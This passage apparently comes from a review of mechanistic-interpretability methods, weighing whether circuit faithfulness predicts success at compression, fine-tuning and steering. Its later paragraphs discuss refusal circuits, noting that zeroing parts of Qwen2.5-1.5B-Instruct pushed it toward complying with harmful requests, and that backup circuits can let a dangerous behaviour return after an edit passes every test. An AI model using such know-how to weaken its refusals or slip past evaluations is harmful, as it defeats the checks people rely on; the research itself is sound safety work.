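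Other uses gave different results. When they stored some of the weights less precisely to save memory, ablation faithfulness predicted how much accuracy survived (ρ = 0.73, over nine methods), but patching faithfulness didn't. When they fine-tuned only the weights that a circuit marked as important, the circuits did no better than random selections of the same size, with an average difference of −0.001 over 16 comparisons.

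A developer who wants a smaller model should measure that model's accuracy, because finding a faithful circuit is neither necessary nor sufficient for the smaller model to be accurate. A useful result also doesn't confirm the explanation behind it, since fine-tuning randomly chosen weights worked about as well as fine-tuning the weights the explanation identified.

The pragmatic test of whether a method works also requires a definition of success. Lan and colleagues point out that whether a method steers a model well depends on what counts as good steering and on whether the benchmark resembles real use. If the benchmark misses important cases, the pragmatic test is as weak as any other test on the wrong prompts.

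| Use | Are prediction and control enough? | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting answers to more prompts of the same kind | Yes | Predictions on new prompts |
| Compressing a model | Yes | The compressed model's accuracy |
| Steering or editing a model | Yes, within the tested conditions | The edit and its side effects |
| Predicting answers to a new kind of prompt | Only with evidence that the explanation transfers | Predictions made before seeing the answers |
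| Explaining how the model reached an answer | No | The internal steps, with rival accounts compared |
| Claiming that a model has no other way to produce a behaviour | No | Completeness, with as many knockouts as possible |

The results of tests on how models refuse harmful requests can depend on the prompts and the type of intervention used. Joshi and colleagues note that changing a model's activations might make it refuse more often on the tested prompts, but that wouldn't establish whether the change works against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Seth and colleagues found a circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that preserved 85% of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests under patching. When they instead replaced everything outside the circuit with zeros, the model leaned towards complying with the harmful requests.

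Successful control is weakest as evidence that something is absent. Suppose a developer ablates the circuit behind a dangerous behaviour and the behaviour stops on every test prompt. For a narrow product, that may be enough. But the model might have a backup, as GPT-2 small does for its name movers. If only an unusual prompt activates that backup, the dangerous behaviour could return after the edit has passed every test.
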